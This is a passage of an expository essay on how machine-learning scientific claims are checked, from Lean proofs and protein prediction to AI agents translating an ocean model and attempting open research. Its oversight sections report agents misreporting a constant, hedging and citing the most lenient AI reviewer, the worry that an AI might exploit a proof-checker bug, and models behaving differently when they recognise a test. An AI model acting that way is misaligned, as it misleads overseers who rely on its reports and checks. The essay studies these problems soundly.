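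Whether an emulator should be used to study the recent climate depends on the statistic needed. An emulator that passed its test on the withheld years can simulate July in the present climate hundreds of times, and a user can compare the average with ERA5. No such comparison exists for a once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave, so it is safer to use the emulator as Lancelin and colleagues did, to choose which physics-based simulations to continue.

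The low confidence in the last column applies to an emulator's own estimate of the warming, even when the emulator is NeuralGCM and it gets the direction right. ACE2S-SHiELD+ is an exception because its training simulations covered conditions on both sides of the test. Researchers can use it with fair confidence to predict what SHiELD would do, but they should also consult several physics-based models to estimate how much real land would warm.

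## Predictions in other sciences that were later tested

Scientific claims differ in how soon and how easily people can check them. Hurricane forecasts are among the quickest to check, and climate projections are among the slowest. A computer can check a formal proof in hours, while a laboratory may need months to determine a protein's structure. Making a proposed crystal can take only days, but identifying the material produced is often harder. A new drug needs years of trials. Machine learning now produces claims of all these kinds, and those that can be checked early show how such claims go wrong and how people find the errors.

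### Computer-checked proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part one half. The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

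A small program called the kernel checks each step of every Lean proof against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if a step does not follow. How the steps were found does not matter, so any mistakes Claude made along the way would not weaken the result, whereas the case for an emulator's projection depends heavily on how the emulator was trained. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, obtained the same results on other computers.

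People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the condition were "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would meet it, so the statement would automatically be true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

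This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. Experts had vetted the version in Lean's standard library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that version exactly.

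Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

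The kernel can also have bugs. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding them, and Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, mentions in *Riemann con leche* the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Several checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among the AIMIP models, because different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages and the checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

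Mathematicians can have a certified proof and still lack an explanation. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, written with AI help, reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that the guide does not yet prove. A proof also has no bearing on nature unless its axioms do. A proof checker could establish that a climate model solves its equations correctly, but not that those equations describe real clouds.

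### Blind tests of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and an experiment can then determine the actual shape. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has organised blind tests of these predictions every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers collect sequences whose structures experimenters have not yet released. Research groups submit their predictions, and independent assessors score them. The target structures therefore cannot be in a program's training data, though similar proteins may be.

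AlphaFold2 nearly solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020. In the 2024 round, CASP16, the best submissions had the right overall fold for every target. One of the hardest targets was a fragment of a bird-virus protein, cut at a site where it is not naturally cut. Part of the fragment folded back on itself, but most programs predicted a long helix there. Yuan and colleagues suspect that cutting the chain changed its shape and that the programs are insensitive to such cuts.

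AlphaFold also reports its own confidence in each amino acid's position. The score, pLDDT, is a prediction of how well the distances between nearby atoms will match the experiment:

LDDT = average share of distances correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little shorter than a typical bond between carbon atoms. If the four shares are 60, 80, 90 and 98 per cent, the score is 82. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared the confidence scores of an earlier AlphaFold with the errors in its predictions.

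| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

For comparison, two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms typically differ by 0.3 Å. The confidence scores therefore give a good idea of where the errors are, but a tenth of the highest-scoring positions were badly wrong, and only the experiments showed which ones.

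*Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) found that AlphaFold3's scores were more accurate than AlphaFold2's, but choosing among predictions remained difficult. For most targets, groups had to pick the five best of 8,040 predicted structures. The best structure picked by any group ranked, on average, 62nd by one measure and 147th by another. These ranks understate how well the groups did, because many of the structures were nearly identical.

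### Complexes unlike the training data

Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar programs on 2,600 complexes released after the programs' training data ended. A later date does not make a complex unfamiliar, so the team also measured how closely each one resembled the training data:

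similarity = (overlap of the binding pockets) × (overlap of the ligands' shapes and chemical features)

If 80 per cent of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50 per cent, the similarity is 40 per cent. Three-quarters of the ligands had a similarity above 50 per cent, even though all the complexes were new. All four programs became less accurate as similarity fell.

The unfamiliar complexes could have been harder to predict for physical reasons. To check this, the team gave a physics-based program the correct shape of each protein and the location of its pocket, and had it place the ligand. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the physics was no harder in the unfamiliar cases. A newer program, Boltz-2, was trained on almost two more years of structures, which made more of the test complexes familiar to it, but it did no better on the unfamiliar ones.

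*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports a more encouraging result for a single viral protein. AlphaFold3 put 92 per cent of 489 ligands in the right part of the binding site and predicted most of their positions to within 2 Å, including those of ligands unlike any in its training data. The two studies are compatible because the protein and its pocket were already well known and only the ligands were new. AlphaFold3 missed all 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had moved to open the pocket.

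The programs' confidence scores help only a little in choosing among their predictions for such complexes. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, took 25 predictions per complex from each of seven programs. The most confident prediction was right 60.4 per cent of the time, against 58.6 per cent for a random pick. In about three-quarters of cases the choice made no difference, because the 25 predictions were all right or all wrong. In the remaining cases, choosing by confidence raised the success rate from 54.3 to 61.4 per cent.

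Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide. The team measured how far each predicted ligand position lay from the three most similar ones:

score = 1 − average of [ min(distance, 2 Å) / 2 Å ]

For example, distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 Å give a score of 0.8. In the tenth of cases with the highest scores, 96.1 per cent of the top-ranked predictions were correct, compared with 5.8 per cent in the lowest tenth. Ranking the cases by the programs' own confidence instead gave 92.1 and 27.3 per cent.

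Users can rely on agreement here, despite the earlier warning about ensembles that share their training data, only because experiments have shown how often agreeing predictions are correct. Even so, among complexes with high agreement but little resemblance to the training data, 36 of 205 top-ranked predictions were wrong.

Researchers can also use experimental results to turn a confidence score into a probability. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, did this for complexes of several proteins by fitting a rising curve to past scores and outcomes. When they applied the curve to a different collection of complexes, it was less accurate than the raw score at two of three quality thresholds. Refitting it with about 30 examples from the new collection made the probabilities more reliable again.

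### Predicted, made, and new materials

Materials scientists have to separate three claims that announcements tend to merge: that a compound should be stable, that somebody has made it, and that it is new and useful. In 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. It is a neural network that predicts the energy of a crystal. A compound counts as stable if

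energy of the compound − energy of the best mixture of competing compounds ≤ 0

"Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" reported 381,000 new stable crystals. Each candidate was checked with a quantum-mechanical calculation, which resembles testing an emulator against a physics-based model. The paper also reported that experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That is good evidence for those compounds, but they are about 0.2 per cent of the total and not a random sample.

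Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence that Google DeepMind's predictions included compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were simple variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. They argued that a compound should not be called a material until somebody has shown a use for it. Google DeepMind stood by its paper. Both positions are tenable, because a crystal can be stable according to the calculation and still have no known use.

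The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tested the second claim. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked the A-Lab's results by hand and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound in which two elements share the same positions at random, whereas the prediction had assigned each element its own positions.

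The calculations make this mistake likely because they describe ordered crystals at absolute zero. Heat favours disorder. If two elements share a position equally, disorder lowers the energy that determines stability by

k · T · ln 2 ≈ 0.06 electronvolts per shared position at 1,000 K

where k is Boltzmann's constant. If one atom in five occupies such a position, that is 0.012 electronvolts per atom, about as large as GNoME's reported average error of 0.011. A prediction can therefore be accurate for the ordered crystal and still name the wrong product.

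Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. His reply supports the work on robotics, but it doesn't justify calling the materials "novel" in the paper's title.

The problem has since recurred. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used their model MatterGen to design a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen with a chosen stiffness, and the measured stiffness was reasonably close to the target, within 20 per cent. But the compound was not new. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, pointed out that its disordered form had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. In both cases, chemists outside the project found the error.

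### Rentosertib and staged trials

In medicine, researchers put a prediction to wider use in stages, as each round of tests supports the next. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick out a protein, TNIK, as a cause of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks TNIK. The prediction is that blocking TNIK will slow the disease. Tests in cells and animals justified giving the drug to healthy volunteers, and the results in those volunteers justified a small trial in patients.

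Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported that trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 who took the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

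The reported margins imply standard errors of about 45 and 49 millilitres, so the difference of 118 has a standard error of

√(45² + 49²) ≈ 67 millilitres

The 95 per cent range, from about −13 to 249, includes zero, which would mean no effect. Picking the best of three schedules also tends to exaggerate the benefit. The result justified a larger trial but not routine treatment. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind regulators normally require before approval.

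Each trial tests rentosertib directly and limits how many people an error could harm, so no one has to decide how far to trust the AI's prediction about TNIK. Even if rentosertib succeeds, judging Insilico's method would require the results of all the drugs it has proposed, including those the company abandoned.

### What climate projection lacks

| | Protein structures | Materials | Medicine | Climate projections |
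|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Thousands of new structures | Possible, but laboratories have made few of the predicted compounds | Many patients per drug, but few AI-designed drugs | One Earth, with one course of emissions |
| Blind targets | CASP, every two years | No established equivalent in these cases | Patients and doctors do not know who received the drug | Future years, but too late to help |
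| Quick outcomes | Often months | Days to make, longer to identify | Years | Decades |
| What revealed the errors | Experiments, with partial warning from confidence scores | Outside chemists | Trials, still under way for rentosertib | For the largest errors so far, physics-based models and theory |

Repeated trials matter most for confidence scores, because calibrating a score requires many outcomes. Quick outcomes help only if someone examines them carefully. The A-Lab's products, for example, were available within days, but other chemists had to establish what they were.

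Climate modellers cannot run repeated trials or get quick outcomes for a warmer world, but they could copy CASP's use of blind targets. A group could run a new physics-based simulation of a warmer climate and keep the output secret until other groups had submitted their emulators' predictions. This would prevent contamination and tuning to the answer. But it would still be a perfect-model test, which compares predictions with a simulation, whereas CASP compares them with real proteins.

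## Overseeing AI systems that produce scientific claims

Language models, AI systems that write text and code, now propose hypotheses, write the programs to test them, analyse the results and draft the papers. They often work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and reacting to the output. People can check this work more thoroughly when they have something to compare it with. In one study from August 2026, agents translated an ocean model into another programming language, and researchers compared the translation with the original. In another study from the same month, agents took on open research questions, and experts' judgement was the only available test.

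### Translating an ocean model

FESOM2 is an ocean and sea-ice model from Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute. Like most climate models, it is written in Fortran, an old language that makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). Some groups have spent years and millions of dollars translating their models, according to Gavin, and most never tried because of the cost. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent running Claude translated the 74,000 lines of FESOM2's core into C and then C++ within weeks. In August, *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) presented a further translation into Python. This version runs on GPUs and can also calculate how a small change in a parameter alters the result.

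The agents translated one routine at a time. The C version saved its intermediate values, and each new routine had to reproduce them to within a fixed limit, so nobody had to decide whether a result looked right. The limit was about 10⁻¹⁵ of each value's size, which is the level of rounding error. Routines that add up many numbers got a looser limit of 10⁻¹², because the Python version adds them in a different order.

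An earlier attempt at translating FESOM2 failed because small "improvements" accumulated, such as an approximate formula in place of a lookup table. Each one gave plausible output and took a long time to track down. The team therefore forbade any change to the calculations, so that any difference from the original beyond rounding counted as a mistake.

A model can be wrong even when each of its routines passes its own test. The team ran the Python and Fortran versions from 1958 to 2019 and compared their statistics, because chaotic eddies make individual days diverge. The versions' average sea surface temperatures for 1980 to 2009 typically differed by 0.004 °C. An earlier Python version had leaked fresh water, and the only symptom was a slow drift in salinity over decades, which a shorter run would not have shown. Because every routine had passed, the fault had to lie where two routines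 joined. The team located it by checking which conservation budget did not balance.

Salinity is still the least satisfactory result, because the difference between the versions grows steadily instead of fluctuating around zero. It reaches about 0.00003 salinity units by 2019 and at that rate would stay below 0.0005 after a thousand years. Most users can ignore a difference that small, but its steady growth may mean that a small discrepancy remains.

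The comparison measures only faithfulness to the original. Both versions differ from observed sea surface temperatures by 0.61 °C, and both make the water too warm where the Gulf Stream leaves the American coast. A perfect-model test of an emulator has the same limitation. The limitation matters much less for a translation, whose whole purpose is to reproduce the original.

### Research questions without a reference answer

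Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets conditions unlike those it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

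The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses close to the authors' own. But they dropped these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that a few unsuccessful signals do not show that no useful signal exists.

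Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them. The verdicts were also clear. But if the graders had disagreed, nobody could have settled the matter with a measurement, as the ocean modellers could.

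The climate checks suggest four lessons for such cases:

- Score the work on outcomes fixed in advance.
- Change the inputs instead of accepting a plausible explanation.
- Do not count a check as independent evidence once the system has been trained to satisfy it.
- Do not count agreement between similar models as separate votes.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

The Fortran model existed before the agents started, so nobody could adjust the target to suit the translation. For an open question, the nearest equivalent is to fix the question, the graders and the scale beforehand, as Kirgis and colleagues did. They also used unpublished papers, which kept the answers out of the agents' training data and off the web.

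Blind peer review offers less protection. Writing a paper with AI costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. The decisions are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they agree on half of those, because an eighth of all papers then get in only with the first committee and another eighth only with the second, for a total of a quarter. One accepted AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence that the system that wrote it does good research.

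The team also asked twelve collaborators to predict the results before seeing any. Of the eleven who answered the question about engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. The median forecast gave a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Without these records, readers could easily have concluded that everyone already knew what agents could and could not do.

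### Changing an input instead of accepting an explanation

A language model can usually explain why its work is correct, but the explanation may be wrong even when it sounds informed. In the translation from Fortran into C, a constant that keeps the time-stepping stable was set to 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.1. A comment in the code gave the wrong value, and the agent reported that value without checking the line that sets it. The simulated Arctic became unstable only after about 110 days, and only with the longer time step used in real simulations. Koldunov and colleagues took several working sessions to find the cause. They then required the agent to quote the file, the line and the literal value whenever it described a constant.

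Interventions helped them narrow down other faults. They could switch off the wind, the heat flux or the movement of sea ice and see whether the disagreement with the original disappeared. They could also feed identical inputs to both versions of a routine, because otherwise a correct routine that receives slightly wrong inputs looks just like a faulty one. The Python version needed a further check on its claims about sensitivity. If f(p) is the model's result for a parameter p, then

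sensitivity ≈ [ f(p + h) − f(p − h) ] / 2h

for a small change h. The program calculates the sensitivity by tracing the code backwards, and the team compared this with what happened when they actually changed p.

An intervention also decided the main claim in one of the rejected papers. The claim was about the method that the agent studying personas used to steer a language model. After an AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result no longer held. The agent's earlier explanation of the result had left out training budget, which it could have held fixed. The agent reported the reversal, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its data.

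### When a check stops being independent

CAMulator's water budget closed perfectly even as its raw rainfall drifted, because a corrector forced the budget to close. Training a language model to satisfy an AI reviewer could similarly make the reviewer's approval less informative. Suppose a reviewer passes every sound paper and 20 per cent of flawed ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 1/0.2 = 5. If the model learns in training to get 90 per cent of its flawed papers past the same reviewer, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

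The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues revised their papers many times in response to reviews, though they did not train on those reviews. They mostly answered fundamental objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found the prose so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI review tools. Their final reports cited its favourable verdict, which would have badly misled anyone who saw only that verdict.

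Koldunov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reserving the Fortran original for the final comparison. The agents built the Python version to match the C translation, so a mistake in either translation would appear when the team compared the finished model with the original. This check was especially important because the agent in the earlier project had also built the testing tools, so a misunderstanding could have entered both the code and its test.

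The long run is no longer a fresh test for salinity, though, because it revealed the leak that the team then repaired. Repeating it shows that the repair worked for those years and that grid. A different grid would test the repaired model independently. The team has run both versions on a finer grid and found broadly similar Gulf Streams, but has left the detailed statistics for later.

Comparison with a reference can also pass when the agent has made a mistake. In one case the agent created a variable but never calculated it, so it stayed at zero. The test still passed because the variable was also empty in the original at that stage. A simple check that the value lay in a physically possible range caught the mistake.

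### Agreement between language models

Asking several AI reviewers instead of one helps less if they make the same mistakes, as in the earlier calculation of shared errors in an ensemble. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong.

| Benchmark | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
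|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little on Helm, where two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, since the regression implies that agreement on errors was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the HuggingFace benchmark, sharing a basic design mattered somewhat more than accuracy.

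The comparison with random answers slightly exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key would also exaggerate it. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer would count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Neither effect seems large enough to explain agreement of 60 per cent, but mistakes in the key could explain some of the link with accuracy.

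To see how this affects a vote, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. The table shows how often they are wrong when they agree.

| Both models wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of questions (independent errors) | 33% | 2.0% |
| 4% of questions | 60% | 3.6% |
| 12% of questions | 60% | 9.1% |

The last row assumes that the models also tend to fail on the same questions, which the agreement figure does not measure. Under that assumption, a user who treated the two models as independent would underestimate the risk by more than a factor of four.

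Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for grading another. The graded model gains a mark whenever both make the same mistake and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 and a weaker model on 60. If they share 9 wrong answers and the weaker model is right on 5 questions that the judge gets wrong, the weaker model's score is 64, which is 4 too high. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90, including 13 that the judge gets wrong, and shares 4 wrong answers with the judge. The stronger model's score is 81, which is 9 too low. In the experiments, judges did overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. Some also markedly overrated models from their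 own company.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 with a different measure, which uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. If this trend continues, each added AI reviewer will provide less extra protection as the reviewers improve. People can still use panels of AI reviewers, but they need questions with known answers to measure how much each extra reviewer improves the panel's accuracy.

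### Scalable oversight

Underrating stronger models is a small example of a problem researchers call scalable oversight, which is how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. The judge may be a person or a more trusted model. If the judge marks answers only against its own knowledge, it penalises the system for correct answers that go beyond that knowledge.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an approach called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, so a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still recognise it once the debaters have exposed the weak points in each other's arguments.

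Debate is appealing partly because it can narrow what the judge has to check. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps and the debaters disagree about the result. If they agree on the halfway value, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. After ten rounds of this, the judge has only one step to check. The ocean modellers used a similar idea without a debate. Their program compared the C and Fortran versions after each of about seventeen parts of a time step and reported the first part where the two differed.

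Many scientific disputes do not shrink to a single mistaken step in this way. For example, whether six failed signals justify giving up on a whole class of methods depends on how well the agent chose those six, what earlier research had found and how large the tests were. Correlated errors are another difficulty, because if both debaters have learned the same false assumption, the one who is supposed to attack it may not know what is wrong with it.

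Weak-to-strong training starts from a different question. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on answers supplied by a weaker one and asked whether the student could do better than its teacher. They measured the share of the gap that the student closed:

gap closed = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong student model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 78, the student has closed 18 points of a 30-point gap, or 60 per cent. The student can outperform the teacher because it may already have learned much of the subject and learn from the teacher mainly which task to perform. Goel and colleagues found that the gains depend heavily on differences in what the two models have learned, which is another reason to worry if models are becoming more alike.

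Calculating the ceiling requires correct answers, so researchers can measure the method's success only on tasks where they would not need it. They must assume that it works as well where the answers are unknown. A climate scientist makes the same kind of assumption after testing an emulator against a physics-based model. The limitation also applies to recent work in which agents do the research themselves. Wen and colleagues (2026) used agents working in parallel to improve weak-to-strong training, and the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the scores came from an automatic test of the resulting models.

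There is much less evidence for tasks where the judge cannot verify the answer. In the rejected papers, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked data. An AI reviewer built into each agent's tools never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record as one with excellent judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell the two apart. An easy first test would be to give the same reviewer the original authors' papers. The AI reviewers also listed the fatal faults among many trivial ones, so an agent or a hurried reader could not easily see which mattered.

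A third dataset from Kim and colleagues shows how hard shared error is to measure on such tasks. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the results with human ratings. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, with a typical correlation of about 0.65. The models may share a bias, but if a person gave a résumé an odd rating, every model would also depart from it in the same direction. Without an agreed right answer, the correlation cannot distinguish bias in the models from noise in the human ratings.

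### Recognising a test

Recent language models sometimes recognise a test from its wording or surroundings and may then behave differently. This is an important limit to the comparison with climate models. An emulator can memorise its training data, as cBottle probably did, but it computes the same function whether or not it is being tested.

An AI system may respond to cues that distinguish a test from ordinary use. If testers observe it only when those cues are present, they can't learn how it behaves without them, however many tasks they try. A climate emulator has the same problem if carbon dioxide and sea temperature always rose together in its training data, because it can't separate their effects. As with the emulator, the remedy is to vary one factor while holding the other fixed. Testers should vary the cue while keeping the task the same, for instance by checking a random sample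 of the system's routine work as thoroughly as they would check a test.

Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that reviewers would assess the papers, partly because they think concealing this is increasingly infeasible with capable models. They acknowledge that the disclosure could have affected how the agents behaved. It probably did not cause the rejections, since an agent that knows it is being graded has more reason to do well, but the study may show the agents at their most careful.

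Whether an AI system recognises a test matters less when people check what it produces. A formal proof that passes the proof checker is valid even if the system recognised a test while writing it. Likewise, the translated ocean model matched the original in the runs the team compared, whether or not the agent treated the work as a test. Recognising tests becomes a danger when people take good behaviour on some tasks as a reason not to check others.

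Many fields also have no equivalent of a conservation law. The ocean modellers used the budgets of water, salt and heat to work out where to look for the leak, but no quantity has to balance in a paper about the personas of language models. A program can check that the code runs, that the tables match the data and that the paper keeps to the page limit. These checks are useful, since both agents' papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, but a badly designed study can pass all of them.

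### Reviewing capacity

Where no automatic check exists, someone has to read the work, and readers are already short of time. Submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, took eight years to double and then two years to double again (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
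| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Papers submitted in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, most people submitted few papers because each took so long to write, and moderators had to restrain only the small number who submitted far more.

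The figures do not show how many of the extra papers are bad, or how many exist because of AI, which Boboris describes as one force behind the increase. But even a light check like arXiv's, in which moderators do not try to establish whether results are correct, can run out of capacity. Careful reading takes far longer. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading each one took experts days. If a thorough review took two working days, the submissions of September 2026 alone would have kept about 4,000 experts busy for a month.

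The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap limits how much science enters the record to what human moderators have time to handle, although researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. The objection is reasonable, because the cap treats careful and careless prolific authors alike. But posting more papers does not make more of them reliable, and readers gain little from the extra speed if they cannot tell which papers to trust.

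### Whether automated checking can keep pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the open-ended tests regularly with newer models. All three co-authored their main evidence, the study with the two rejected papers, so it does not independently confirm their view. Their view does fit the record in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject invalid attempts and Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

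Other researchers expect automated checking to keep up with AI systems. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so AI assistants can help people supervise systems that do things people cannot. The ocean translation supports this for work that can be checked against a reference. Koldunov and colleagues say their layers of tests turned silent errors in the physics into failures they could locate at once. People still set the strategy and recognised subtle physical errors that the tests had flagged but not explained.

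The rejected papers also partly support Leike's argument, because the AI reviewers noticed faults that the agents had not avoided. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to rapid progress if developers trained research agents against it. But that reviewer could then no longer serve as a check, so developers would need another that was not used in the training and that preferably makes different mistakes.

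Neither side can yet cite an AI reviewer with a known error rate on open-ended science. Measuring one would be slow but possible. Researchers could publish an AI reviewer's verdicts on new papers before anyone tries to replicate them, and other researchers could later count how many of the approved findings held up. They would also have to replicate some of the rejected papers, because otherwise a reviewer that approved only the safest claims would look better than it is.
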